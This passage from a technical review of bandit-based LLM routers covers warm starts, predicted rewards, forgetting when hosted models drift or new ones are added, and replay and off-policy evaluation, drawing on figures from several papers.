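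Taberner-Miller derives $n_{\text{eff}}$ from a more intuitive number, the number of queries after which new evidence should weigh as much as the prior, and sets that number to 500. All evidence in this router loses 0.3% of its weight with every query, so 500 new scores can match the weight of 1,164 old ones. But the derivation assumes that the model receives all 500 queries. By the same arithmetic, a model that receives 5% of the traffic needs about 1,400 queries to the router. Without the fading, it would need 1,164 scores of its own, which would take about 23,000 queries. A prior that underrates a model therefore takes longest to correct, because the router seldom calls that model.

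Taberner-Miller varied the prior's strength, $n_{\text{eff}}$, from 431 to 68,298, adjusting the rate of fading each time, and average quality across budgets changed by less than 0.25%. The old and new questions came from the same benchmarks, so the prior was never badly wrong.

Theoretical work on bandits studies the case where old and new data differ. *Online Transfer Learning* (2021) gives an example in which a learner wrongly assumes that an old parameter and a new one differ by at most 0.1, and ends with more regret than a learner that has no old data. *Hypothesis Transfer in Bandits by Weighted Models* (2022) keeps the old LinUCB weights as a separate model and shifts influence between it and a new one. With this method, the regret bound rises by at most a constant even if the old model is useless.

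*Asymptotically Optimal Problem-Dependent Bandit Policies for Transfer Learning* (2025) gives a test, for bandits without context, of whether old data on an arm can save trials in the long run. The arm's old average plus the largest shift the operator thinks possible must be below the best arm's average. In Taberner-Miller's pool, Llama averaged 0.793, Mistral 0.923 and Gemini 0.932. If a new group of users could move a model's average by at most 0.10, Llama could reach only 0.893, so a router that optimizes only for quality would not need to try it. Mistral could overtake Gemini, so the old data would not rule it out. In the paper's simulations, old data beat a fresh start only when both the actual shift and the largest shift assumed were small.

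A service's own logs are less useful than their size suggests, because they contain few scores for the models that its router avoided. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) simulates the effect of a similar gap with four arms over 100,000 rounds. With 500 informative old scores for each arm, regret stayed almost at zero. When a bandit algorithm had collected the 2,000 old scores, regret began to rise earlier, because the algorithm had rarely chosen the weak arms.

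### Complete scores before launch

A router can start from data in which every model has been scored on the same queries, which Bao and colleagues call a full-information warm start. The starting weights come from the usual ridge regression, which needs only one matrix inversion for all the models because they answer the same queries. Once deployed, the router can keep these weights fixed or continue learning from the models it calls.

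Their pool has ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two DeepSeek models. They trained on an internal set of prompts and 5,000 prompts from RouterBench, after removing 1,135 that closely resembled RouterArena's test queries. The table gives Arena scores on RouterArena's 8,400 queries.

| Router | Scores it learned from | Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Always DeepSeek-chat | none | 70.31 |
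| LinUCB | RouterBench, one model per prompt | 69.81 |
| Thompson sampling | the same | 70.00 |
| Epsilon-greedy LinUCB | the same | 70.71 |
| LinUCB after forced trials of every model | the same | 70.74 |
| Submitted router | internal prompts with all ten models, then RouterBench with one model per prompt | 72.08 |
| Ridge fit, default settings | RouterArena's own queries, all ten models | 73.54 |
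| Ridge fit, tuned settings | the same | 74.05 |
| Oracle | – | 80.72 |

The four routers that started without earlier data did about as well as always calling DeepSeek-chat, and two of them did worse. If each of the 5,000 prompts gave one score, each model received about 500 scores on average, only slightly more than the router's 424 weights for that model. Thompson sampling sent 73% of queries to one model.

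The submitted router scored 1.3 points higher than the best of these four. Complete scores on the internal prompts may explain the gain, but the router also learned from more prompts, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

The two ridge fits are an even less certain guide to the value of complete scores, and Bao and colleagues label them as diagnostic. The 3.3-point gap between the tuned fit and the best router that started without earlier data combines the effects of three changes: ten scores per query instead of one, training queries of the same kind as the test queries, and testing on queries the fit had already used. A fit to all 50,000 RouterBench scores, tested on RouterArena, would have isolated the first change. Bao and colleagues had collected those scores but do not report such a run.

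The researchers work for Continuum AI, which sells the router, and the warm-up prompts are internal, so outsiders cannot repeat the training. The score of 72.08 comes from a public benchmark, but the router's weights were fixed during that test, so it did not measure how well the router learns in service.

### Predicted rewards for models the router did not call

Complete scores can also train the kind of predictor that Sridhar and colleagues use to fill in missing rewards. They propose two routers that learn from its predictions, CABS-C and CABS-D. In each round, CABS-C works as follows:

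1. It decides at random which other models will receive a predicted reward if it calls a given model.
2. It picks a model with its version of SquareCB and receives the real reward.
3. The predictor takes the query, the chosen model and its score, and estimates how much better or worse each linked model would have done. If the chosen model scored 0.9 and the predictor expects another to do 0.3 worse, the predicted score is 0.6, less the weighted cost.
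4. The router corrects for the predictor's average error on each model. If the predictions for a model have run 0.05 above the router's own estimates so far, it subtracts 0.05.
5. It pools the real and predicted rewards, adjusts them for how likely it was to observe each one, and fits a single set of weights for each model.

The links have little to do with similarity, despite the emphasis on correlated models. Assuming the paper's link function is the usual logistic curve, two models have a 50% chance of a link if they are predicted to do equally well, and a 73% chance if one is predicted to succeed completely and the other to fail. The experiments used only the predictions that differed most from the chosen model's score. On RouterBench, using every prediction instead lowered CABS-D's average reward by about 0.03.

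If each query brings $m$ predicted rewards, CABS-C's regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{dK}{m+1}\,T\log\frac{T}{d}}+\varepsilon_n\sqrt{\frac{K^2}{m+1}\,T}$$

up to logarithms, where $\varepsilon_n$ limits the random error in a prediction. The first term is the usual linear bound divided by $\sqrt{m+1}$, so four accurate predictions per query would cut it by a factor of 2.2. The second term is the price of noisy predictions.

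The second term is smaller than the first whenever $\varepsilon_n$ is below about $\sqrt{d/K}$. That limit is 3.4 in the RouterBench experiment, which has 128 context numbers and eleven models, while errors in scores between 0 and 1 cannot normally exceed 1. The bound therefore implies that noise should hardly matter there. Yet CABS-C earned less than LinUCB at medium and high weights on cost, and at every weight on SPROUT.

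This is probably because the bound assumes that the predictor's error for each model is a fixed average plus noise that averages out to zero. Sridhar and colleagues found that the predictor's actual errors depended on the query. A simple regression on the query's embedding predicted them 5% to 13% better than a fixed average for each model. Because CABS-C pools everything into one set of weights, these errors end up in its estimates.

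### Keeping two learners apart

CABS-D runs a plain SquareCB router, which learns only from real rewards, beside a CABS-C router, which learns from both. Each gives every model a probability, and CABS-D draws its choice from a weighted mix of the two. After each round, it lowers a learner's weight by a factor that depends on its estimated loss, so the learner with better results gains influence. Up to logarithms, its regret is at most of order

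$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{dK}{m+1}\,T\log\frac{T}{d}}+\varepsilon_n\sqrt{\frac{K^2}{m+1}\,T},\;\;\sqrt{dKT\log\frac{T}{d}}\right\}$$

The second expression is the bound for a router without predictions. If the predictions are useless, CABS-D should do at most modestly worse than that router, because it has to learn which of the two to follow.

The separation is incomplete, however, because CABS-D uses predicted rewards to estimate the loss of the CABS-C learner. If the predictor overrates a bad model, it therefore also makes the learner that relies on those predictions look better than it is.

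To test this protection, Sridhar and colleagues corrupted the predictions on RouterBench by lowering them by 0.2 for the better half of the models, raising them by 0.2 for the worse half and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. At low weights on cost, CABS-D's average regret rose from 0.214 to 0.246 per query, compared with 0.261 for LinUCB. CABS-D thus kept about a third of its lead even with very poor predictions. The remaining lead may come from SquareCB's way of exploring, but the researchers do not report results for SquareCB on its own.

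### Bandit, offline and complete feedback compared

Sridhar and colleagues ran all these types of router on three recorded datasets. One of them, Open LLM Leaderboard v2, covers 18 open models and has an answer key. The table gives the average reward after subtracting the cost penalty. Low weights on cost range from $\rho=0$ to 300, and high weights from 800 to 1,000.

| Router | Leaderboard, low | RouterBench, low | SPROUT, low | Leaderboard, high | RouterBench, high | SPROUT, high |
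|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT, offline | 0.5118 | 0.6457 | 0.7615 | 0.1948 | 0.3960 | 0.4560 |
| Nearest neighbors, offline | 0.4045 | 0.5920 | 0.7196 | 0.1268 | 0.4704 | 0.5017 |
| LinUCB | 0.4876 | 0.6276 | 0.7579 | 0.1817 | 0.5082 | 0.6110 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.5017 | 0.6514 | 0.7628 | 0.1822 | 0.5381 | 0.6200 |
| BaRP | 0.4819 | 0.6350 | 0.7378 | 0.1875 | 0.4251 | 0.6246 |
| CABS-D, linear | 0.5328 | 0.6754 | 0.7715 | 0.1951 | 0.5466 | 0.6265 |
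| LinUCB with complete feedback | 0.5630 | 0.6838 | 0.7957 | 0.2345 | 0.5660 | 0.6643 |

At low weights on cost, CARROT, which stops learning before the test, beat LinUCB on all three datasets. At higher weights, it still beat LinUCB on the Leaderboard but did much worse than LinUCB on the other two datasets. This is probably because CARROT has to predict each answer's cost, and at $\rho=1{,}000$ an error of $0.0002 changes the reward by 0.2.

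The last row is a benchmark for the other routers. On RouterBench at low weights, LinUCB earned 0.6276 with bandit feedback and 0.6838 with complete feedback. CABS-D earned 0.6754, which closes 85% of the gap. This was the largest share it closed across all three datasets and all weights. The smallest was 14%, on SPROUT at medium weights.

The routers described as starting from nothing also used earlier data. Every bandit router in the comparison used a context of 128 numbers from a network that Sridhar and colleagues had trained offline, and the predictor is part of the same network. The RouterBench training split has about 25,000 queries with complete scores, all from the same benchmark as the test queries. Predictions would probably be less accurate for a company whose customers ask different questions.

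The choice of encoder sometimes mattered more than the choice of algorithm. When Sridhar and colleagues replaced the original encoder with the smaller MiniLM, LinUCB's reward on RouterBench at high weights fell from 0.508 to 0.356. This loss was four times as large as CABS-D's gain over LinUCB with the original encoder.

A single fixed model is a strong competitor here too. Calling Yi-34B for every RouterBench query would earn about 0.63 at low weights, 0.58 at medium and 0.54 at high, based on the researchers' averages for Yi and assuming that its right and wrong answers cost the same. LinUCB earned 0.628, 0.544 and 0.508, no better than Yi at any weight. CABS-D earned 0.675, 0.582 and 0.547, and clearly beat Yi only at low weights.

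## Models that change and models added during deployment

A router's starting estimates describe the models as they were when someone scored them. If a provider later changes a model, the old scores become misleading, and a newly released model has no scores at all.

The provider of a hosted language model can change its weights, safety policies or serving software without changing the address that customers call (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each of which is one model hosted by one company. They compared the first token's probabilities over time and found 37 likely changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a pool of ten models would have about nine changes a year. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning,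 so some of these changes may hardly have affected quality. None of the 37 occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. In one drastic case, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

Quality can also fall by accident. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, bugs degraded some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One bug affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, almost four weeks later. Early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem.

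New models, meanwhile, appear every month. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, already offered more than 500 models in 2025.

### Why ordinary LinUCB reacts slowly

LinUCB adds every score to its totals and never removes one, so a score from last year counts as much as one from today. Suppose a model has averaged 0.92 and its quality drops to 0.75. The table shows how many new scores the router needs before its estimate falls below 0.85, if the model receives every query and the router ignores context. The last column uses the forgetting method described below.

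| Scores before the drop | New scores needed, ordinary LinUCB | New scores needed, with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 145 |
| 5,000 | 3,500 | 177 |
| 50,000 | 35,000 | 177 |

When a model gets worse, ordinary LinUCB needs 0.7 new scores for every old one to adjust, regardless of how much traffic the service gets. If the model did well for 100 days, it would have to do badly for another 70 before LinUCB adjusted.

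### Geometric forgetting

Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, proposed a version of LinUCB in which old evidence gradually loses weight. Taberner-Miller uses this method, called *geometric forgetting*, in a router. When a score for model $a$ arrives, the router first shrinks that model's stored statistics and then adds the new score:

$$A_a\leftarrow\gamma^{\Delta}A_a+x_tx_t^{\top},\qquad b_a\leftarrow\gamma^{\Delta}b_a+r_tx_t$$

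Here $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1, and $\Delta$ is the number of queries since the model's last update. Shrinking $A_a$ and $b_a$ reduces the weight of the old evidence, so the next score moves the estimate further. Shrinking alone does not change the estimate, because the factor cancels in $\hat\theta_a=A_a^{-1}b_a$.

Taberner-Miller sets $\gamma$ to 0.997, so a score keeps half its weight after 231 queries, 37% after 333 and 5% after 1,000. A service with 10 queries a second receives 333 queries in about half a minute, while one with 100 queries a day takes more than three days.

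Because $\Delta$ counts all queries, the router retains less evidence about models it rarely calls. If a model answers every query, the evidence about it levels off at the equivalent of $1/(1-0.997) \approx 333$ scores. If it answers one query in 20, the evidence levels off at about 17 scores, fewer than the 26 weights the router has to estimate for it.

Regret also needs a new definition when the models change. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) uses *dynamic regret*, which compares each choice with the best choice under the true weights at that moment. The paper measures drift as the total distance those weights move.

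### Uncertainty about neglected models

Forgetting makes the router explore more. In ordinary LinUCB, the width, which measures uncertainty, shrinks towards zero as scores accumulate. When forgetting limits the evidence to 333 scores' worth and the context has 26 numbers, the width stays at about √(26/333), or 0.28, so the uncertainty bonus never disappears.

A model that the router has stopped calling receives no scores, so its stored statistics do not shrink. The router therefore raises the model's uncertainty directly when it computes the bonus:

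$$v_a=\frac{x_t^{\top}A_a^{-1}x_t}{\max(\gamma^{\Delta_a},\,1/200)}$$

The bonus is $\alpha\sqrt{v_a}$, and $\Delta_a$ is the number of queries since the router last called the model or received a score for it. The bonus is 1.6 times as large after 333 idle queries and 4.5 times as large after 1,000. The 1/200 caps it at about 14 times its starting size, which it reaches after roughly 1,760 idle queries. Without a cap, the bonus would eventually exceed any cost penalty and force the router to call an expensive model regardless of the budget. Even below the cap, extra trials of expensive models raise spending, which the budget pacer must then correct.

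Taberner-Miller sets $\alpha$ to only 0.01, so the cap on the uncertainty bonus may be too low to bring a model back into use. A model that has been answering half of all queries has a bonus of about 0.004 on a typical query, which can rise to 0.056 under the cap. Mistral's cost penalty is 0.100 larger than Llama's, so the bonus alone would not offset the difference.

### A drop in quality at the same price

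Taberner-Miller tested the router on a simulated sudden fault in Mistral-Large. The simulation had three phases of 608 queries. In the second phase, Mistral's reward fell to 0.75, about 18% below normal, while its price stayed the same. In the third, its reward returned to normal. The router could detect the fault only from the scores of answers from the models it chose.

With a ceiling of $0.00066 per query, Mistral's share of queries fell from 71% to 50% during the fault and rose to only 54% afterward. The router's average reward was 0.885 in the first phase and 0.863 in the third, or 97.5% of its first-phase level. Always calling Llama would have scored about 90% of that level, so the router recovered roughly three quarters of the reward that Mistral's return could restore.

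The router also adapted only partly to the fault. It kept sending some queries to Mistral, which at 0.75 was worse on average than the much cheaper Llama (0.793). A router that ignored the query would have had no reason to call Mistral. Some of these calls may have been for questions on which Llama does especially badly, and others came before the estimates had adjusted.

Without a budget limit, average reward did not fall during the fault (0.925 before and 0.926 during it), because Gemini took over many of Mistral's queries. The cost rose by 24%.

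In a second set of simulations, the router took longer to recover from larger faults. It regained at least 97% of its earlier reward within 608 queries when the fault lowered quality by up to about 17%, and within 1,216 queries for faults of up to about 30%. At 100 queries a day, 608 queries take about six days and 1,216 take about twelve.

The test suited the router because Taberner-Miller had chosen the router's settings on other questions by simulating a failure of the same model for about the same number of queries. None of the comparison routers combined the budget pacer with full memory, so the results do not show how much of the recovery came from forgetting.

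### Adding a model to the pool

To add a model, the router only has to create a pair of statistics, $A_a$ and $b_a$, and to remove one it deletes them. Getting the router to call a new model is harder. With no earlier data and a ridge setting of $\lambda=1$, the new model starts with a predicted reward of 0 and a bonus of about 0.05. The established models have predicted rewards of 0.8 or more, so the router would never choose the new one.

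When a new model is added, Taberner-Miller sends it the next 20 queries. The simulations added Gemini-2.5-Flash to the three existing models after 608 queries, with 20 runs at each of four budget levels.

| New model | Result |
|---|---|
| Good and cheap | in steady use within about 142 queries in all 80 runs |
| Good but expensive | used little when the budget was tight |
| Bad but cheap | rejected in every run |

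By the end, the router sent about 10% of queries to the good, cheap version under a loose budget and 4% under a tight one. Adding this version did not cause the router to exceed its spending limits.

Twenty scores give a rough estimate of a new model's average quality. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.045. That is precise enough to identify a bad model, but not to rank two models as close as Mistral and Gemini, which differ by 0.009. Twenty scores are also too few to estimate 26 weights, so the router has to learn later which queries suit the new model.

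Trying all 500 models on OpenRouter this way would take 10,000 queries, or 100 days of traffic for the smaller service. An operator has to first shortlist models or grade each candidate on a few prompts offline, as the method based on identity vectors does.

### How MixLLM updates its pool

The router in *MixLLM* keeps a separate predictor for each model, so adding or removing a model leaves the other predictors unchanged. *MixLLM* tests this by adding two Llama 3.1 models to the eleven in RouterBench. The best reported tradeoff improved from 97.25% of GPT-4's quality at 24% of its cost to 98.55% at 17%.

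However, the new models answered every query in the dataset, so their predictors could train on roughly 29,000 scored answers each. This shows that new models can improve a router, but not that the router can learn about them from few scored answers during deployment. The design is also not fully modular, because all the models share the network that learns from users' yes-or-no feedback, and that network needs a new output for each model added.

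After deployment, MixLLM keeps training on the results of the models it chooses. The experiment split the training queries into an offline part, with scores for every model, and an online part.

| Share of training queries used offline | Offline only | Plus online scores | Plus online yes-or-no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75.54% | 76.45% | 75.93% |
| 50% | 71.98% | 72.99% | 72.37% |
| 30% | 69.74% | 71.29% | 70.65% |

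Online learning raised quality in every case. But having complete scores for 80% of the queries, without online learning, gave a better result (75.54%) than an even split with online learning (72.99%). The yes-or-no feedback was simulated by counting a user as satisfied if the answer scored above 0.7 and took less than 15 seconds.

The models did not change during these tests, so the gains show that more data helps, not that the router can follow a drifting model. MixLLM's uncertainty tables only accumulate evidence, so a model the router stopped choosing a year ago does not regain its uncertainty bonus, whereas in Taberner-Miller's router it would.

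### How fast to forget

Forgetting discards useful evidence when nothing has changed. When Taberner-Miller tuned the router only on stable data, the best setting was $\gamma=1$, which means no forgetting. Balancing this result against performance during a simulated failure gave $\gamma=0.997$, which lowered the stable-data measure by only about 0.08%.

Lee and Wong use a rolling window instead, which keeps recent scores at full weight and drops the rest. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the part of their regret bound that depends on the window gives an average loss per query of

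$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{\rho W}}+\frac{W V_T}{T}$$

Here $W$ is the window's length in queries, $\rho$ is the share of queries on which every model gets a score, and $s$ is the number of context features that matter. $V_T$ is the total change in the models' quality and costs over $T$ queries. A longer window reduces the first term, which comes from too few scores, and increases the second, which comes from outdated scores. If quality and costs change one-eighth as much per query, the best window is four times as long.

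By this reasoning, a memory of 333 queries is far too short for a busy service. At 0.86 changes a year, an endpoint changes about once every 14 months, but the service with 10 queries a second would forget most of its evidence within a minute or two. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.9999988 would give it a memory of about a day.

Forgetting also made little difference in Lee and Wong's synthetic test, where the models changed twice in 4,800 queries. A router with a 700-query window and one that kept its full history both earned 97.6% of what a router with the true averages earned. A router that stopped learning after the first 400 queries earned 96.9%. All of them had the same short history of scores for every model, so old evidence had little time to build up.

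A router could also discount past evidence only for a model that has changed. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that their hourly check would cost 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, though only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned the probabilities it needs. The 2026 method uses only the output and costs about 52 cents a year. Either check could trigger new trials of the affected model, but the router would still need scores to tell whether the model had improved or worsened.

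### Late, rare and noisy scores

Taberner-Miller has not tested the router on late, rare or noisy scores. In the simulations, the same answer always received the same score.

Late scores delay the bandit's reaction to a change, whatever the value of $\gamma$. If ratings take an hour, the service with 10 queries a second routes 36,000 queries before it receives the first score for the changed model.

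A router with a short memory averages over fewer scores, so noise affects its estimates more. With $\gamma=0.997$ and scores that vary by 0.2, a model's estimated average stays uncertain by about 0.008, even if the model answers every query. If each answer affected by Anthropic's bug had lost 0.2 points, the average would have fallen by 0.0016 at first, too little for the router to detect, and by 0.032 in the worst hour.

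Rare scores are the hardest problem for a small service. If users rate 1% of answers, a memory of 333 queries contains about three ratings for the whole pool of models. Keeping 333 ratings requires a memory of 33,300 queries, or a $\gamma$ of 0.99997. Receiving that many queries takes under an hour at 10 queries a second, but 333 days at 100 queries a day. By then the provider may well have changed the model again, so the smaller service would have to pay a judge to score more of its answers.

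## How routers are tested: replayed data, logs and live use

Taberner-Miller simulated Mistral's fault and Gemini's price cut by altering recorded scores and prices. Nearly all other evidence on bandit routers also comes from recorded data. Whether this evidence applies to a live service depends on how closely the recorded scores resemble the feedback the service gets, and on whether the router's choices affect anything besides the current query's score.

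### Replay

A replay experiment uses a table of every model's recorded score and cost on every query. A simulator goes through the queries one at a time and shows the router only the entry for the model it picks.

Replaying recorded scores is a sound test for separate questions, as Gonuguntla (2026) points out in *The Replay Gap*, because the query does not depend on the router's choice. The router receives the same scores it would have received in live use during the recording. Researchers can also compare any number of algorithms on the same queries without paying for more answers.

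Recorded data differs from live use. Few of the scores come from real users, and they usually arrive immediately and for every query. Most tables hold one answer per model and query, so calling a model twice on the same query gives the same result. The models in the table are also often older than the ones a service would choose today.

Tuning is also easier in replay than in live use. A researcher can try dozens of exploration settings on the same table and keep the best. A live service handles its traffic only once, and its users receive the answers a bad setting produces.

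### Judging a new router by an old router's logs

A service without a complete table still has its logs, which record each query's context, the model the old router called and the score. *Off-policy evaluation* uses these logs to estimate how well a different router would have done. This is difficult because the old router decided which queries each model answered.

In this invented example, an old router handled 1,000 queries, half easy and half hard. It called a small model with probability 0.9 on easy queries and 0.2 on hard ones, and otherwise called a large model.

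| Logged answers | Number | Average score | Probability of that choice | Weight of each answer | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, easy | 450 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 450 |
| Small model, hard | 100 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 5 | 200 |
| Large model, easy | 50 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 10 | 475 |
| Large model, hard | 400 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 400 |

Simple averages from this log are 0.81 for the small model and 0.82 for the large one. They make the models look nearly equal because the small model answered mostly easy queries.

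The *inverse-propensity* estimate corrects for this by giving more weight to answers that the old router was unlikely to collect. Horvitz and Thompson proposed such weights for sample surveys in 1952. For a new router $\pi$ and $n$ logged queries, the estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf 1\{\pi(x_i)=a_i\}}{p_i}\,r_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the model the old router called, $r_i$ is that model's score, and $p_i$, the *propensity*, is the probability that the old router would choose it. The indicator is 1 if the new router would have made the same choice and 0 otherwise. An easy query had a 10% chance of reaching the large model and counts ten times if it did, so each query counts once on average.

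The estimate for a router that always calls the large model is (475 + 400) / 1,000, or 0.875. The estimate is 0.65 for a router that always calls the small model, and 0.85 for one that sends easy queries to the small model and hard ones to the large model. All three estimates match the true averages.

In real logs, the number of queries that reach each model varies by chance. If 57 easy queries had reached the large model instead of 50, the estimate for always calling it would have risen from 0.875 to 0.94, and a difference of seven is common. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ removes most of this error and gives 0.88.

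This estimate applies to a router whose rule stays the same. A learning router changes its rule after every score, so researchers replay a log to it and show it only the scores for queries on which it picks the same model as the old router. The Yahoo team tested LinUCB this way, using visits for which the website had picked articles at random. If an old router chose among ten models with equal probability, 100,000 logged queries would give a new router about 10,000 rounds to learn from.

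### Why the old router needs to choose at random

LinUCB always calls the model with the highest total, so it calls that model with probability 1 and every other model with probability 0. Suppose the old router in the example had sent every easy query to the small model and every hard one to the large model. The estimate for always calling the large model would then be 0.40, because the log has no scores for the large model on easy queries. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 0.80, which is also wrong. Such a log gives a reliable estimate only for a rule that makes the same choices as the old router.

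LinUCB's choices change as it learns, so it may send similar queries to different models in different weeks. An analyst could compare those weeks, but would have to assume that the users and the models stayed the same.

Epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and SquareCB all give models other than the one the router rates highest some chance of being chosen. The service has to store the probability of each choice at the time, because the router's estimates change after the next score. Epsilon-greedy and SquareCB compute this probability directly. For Thompson sampling, the service can estimate it by repeating the random draws.

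The trials a router makes to learn also let the service judge other routers. In Taberner-Miller's pool, random trials on 5% of queries would cost about $23 per 100,000 queries if Mistral handled the rest. Gemini would answer about 1,700 of those queries. If scores vary by 0.2, that is enough to estimate Gemini's average to within about 0.005. This is only just precise enough to distinguish it from Mistral's average, which is 0.009 lower. The same log could also be used to test any other rule for choosing among the three models.

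A cost limit can remove this benefit even from a router that explores at random. Taberner-Miller's budget pacer excludes Gemini whenever the extra cost penalty is above zero. Gemini then has probability 0 of being chosen, so reweighting cannot make up for its missing answers.

### Learning a router from logs

A service can also train a new router on its logs. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, in *Causal LLM Routing*, do this by estimating the missing scores:

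1. A set of decision trees estimates $\hat p_a(x)$, the probability that the old router would call model $a$ on query $x$.
2. A neural network predicts $\hat r_a(x)$, the reward that model $a$ would earn. The reward is accuracy minus $\lambda$ times the cost in dollars.
3. For every model and every logged query, the method computes a *doubly robust* estimate, which corrects the prediction whenever the log contains a real score:

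$$\hat y_i(a)=\hat r_a(x_i)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=a\}}{\hat p_a(x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r_a(x_i)\big)$$

4. A second network learns to give each model a probability $f_a(x)$ so that the average regret, measured by these estimates, is as small as possible:

$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_a\hat y_i(a)-\sum_a f_a(x_i)\,\hat y_i(a)\Big)$$

The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the probabilities or the predictions are right, and it varies less than an estimate from weighting alone. In the example with 57 easy queries, suppose the network predicts 0.90 for the large model on easy queries, which is 0.05 too low, and is correct on hard ones. The estimate for always calling the large model is then 0.88, compared with 0.94 from the weights alone.

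Tsiourvas and colleagues tested the method on SPROUT, which has scores for 13 models. They built an artificial log by drawing one model per prompt and hiding the other models' scores. The table gives the average reward on a 100-point scale.

| Training method | λ = 0 | λ = 500 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete scores for every model | 85.99 | 66.97 | 58.83 |
| Log, regret-minimizing network | 84.97 | 65.51 | 56.95 |
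| Log, nearest-neighbor version of CARROT | 84.52 | 63.38 | 56.99 |
| Log, separate reward prediction for each model | 83.34 | 63.19 | 54.33 |
| Log, ignoring how the old router chose | 66.88 | 54.08 | 38.97 |

The regret-minimizing network had only a thirteenth of the scores but came within one to two points of a router that had all of them. A nearest-neighbor method did almost as well at two of the three settings, so the network's training objective matters less than handling the log correctly.

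The artificial log was much more useful than a real one would be. With right-or-wrong scores, the rule for drawing models gave each one a probability between 3% and 18.5% on every prompt, whereas a service in normal operation would send most queries to one or two models. With such mild selection, the loss of 11 to 18 points from ignoring it is surprising, and part of that gap may come from the baseline's design.

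The method also assumes that the query's features explain the old router's choices. In the test, a model's chance of selection rose by up to 2.7 times if it had answered that prompt well, which no router could know in advance. Real logs can have a similar problem when users pick the model themselves. Someone who selects a slow reasoning model may have a harder question than the embedding shows, and the log would then make that model look worse than it is.

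### When an answer changes the next question

Logs and replay both treat each query as a separate event, but in a conversation the user's next message depends on the last answer. A table of recorded answers also grows quickly, because each answer becomes part of the next prompt. With six models and four steps, the table would need 1,554 answers per opening question, compared with six for a single step.

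*Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits Under Unstructured Context Evolution* (Poon, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adapts the bandit to conversations of at most $H$ steps. At each step the router embeds the current prompt, calls a model, and observes whether the user is satisfied. If so, the conversation ends. Otherwise an unknown process turns the prompt and the answer into a new prompt, and the router chooses again.

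Poon and colleagues argue that a router cannot learn this process, since predicting how a prompt will develop takes about as much skill as answering it. They therefore do not compare the router with the best sequence of models. Their measure, *myopic regret*, compares each choice with the best model for the prompt as it stands:

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H_t}\Big(\max_a x_{t,h}\cdot\theta_a-x_{t,h}\cdot\theta_{a_{t,h}}\Big)$$

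Here $x_{t,h}$ is the context at step $h$ of conversation $t$, and $H_t$ is the number of steps the conversation took. The measure does not penalize the router for an answer that leaves the conversation in a worse state.

Suppose model A satisfies the user on the first attempt 50% of the time and model B 45%. If A fails, the best model for the new prompt succeeds 20% of the time, because A's wrong answer is misleading. If B fails, the best model succeeds 60% of the time, because B's answer is at least partly useful. A router with no myopic regret starts with A, which satisfies 60% of users within two steps, although starting with B would satisfy 78%.

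The algorithm runs LinUCB at every step, with a separate record for each model. Poon and colleagues call it *Greedy LinUCB* because it chooses each model based only on the next answer, but it keeps the uncertainty bonus, with $\alpha$ set to 0.675. Its myopic regret grows at most in proportion to $d\sqrt{KTH}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is LinUCB's usual bound with $TH$ choices in place of $T$.

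Two variants work within a budget for each conversation. The *budget-aware* router divides an optimistic estimate of each model's reward by a low estimate of its cost, and calls the model with the highest ratio that still fits the budget. This tends to favor cheap models and leave strong ones for later, when the user may already have left. The *knapsack* router finds the set of models with the highest total reward that the budget can cover and calls the strongest first, but it has no regret bound.

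In the experiments, the routers chose among six models on four sets of exam and mathematics questions, with up to four attempts per question. The table shows averages over the four sets.

| Router | Right on the first attempt | Right within four attempts | Cost per thousand questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy LinUCB | 47.9% | 72.0% | $1.51 |
| Budget-aware | 52.4% | 69.2% | $0.26 |
| Knapsack | 71.1% | 74.8% | $0.33 |
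| MixLLM | not reported | 64.3% | $2.27 |
| MetaLLM, another bandit router | not reported | 57.3% | $0.45 |

MixLLM and MetaLLM also had four attempts, but after a failure they resent the prompt to the same model. The experiment therefore mostly measures the benefit of switching models after a failure. Trying the models in a fixed order would give some of the same benefit, but Poon and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

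The routers also had better feedback than a service would get. They received feedback on whether the answer was correct after each attempt, and on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro, each wrong answer also ruled out an option. Poon and colleagues leave routing with late, rare and unreliable feedback to future work.

The knapsack router's score of 60.4% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, is hard to reconcile with the single models' scores. None of the six models scored above 20%, and their scores add up to 60%. Even if no two models ever solved the same problem, a perfect router could expect only about 60% on its first attempt. The single models probably ran under different conditions from the routers, so their scores are not a reliable baseline.

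### Agents that switch models midway

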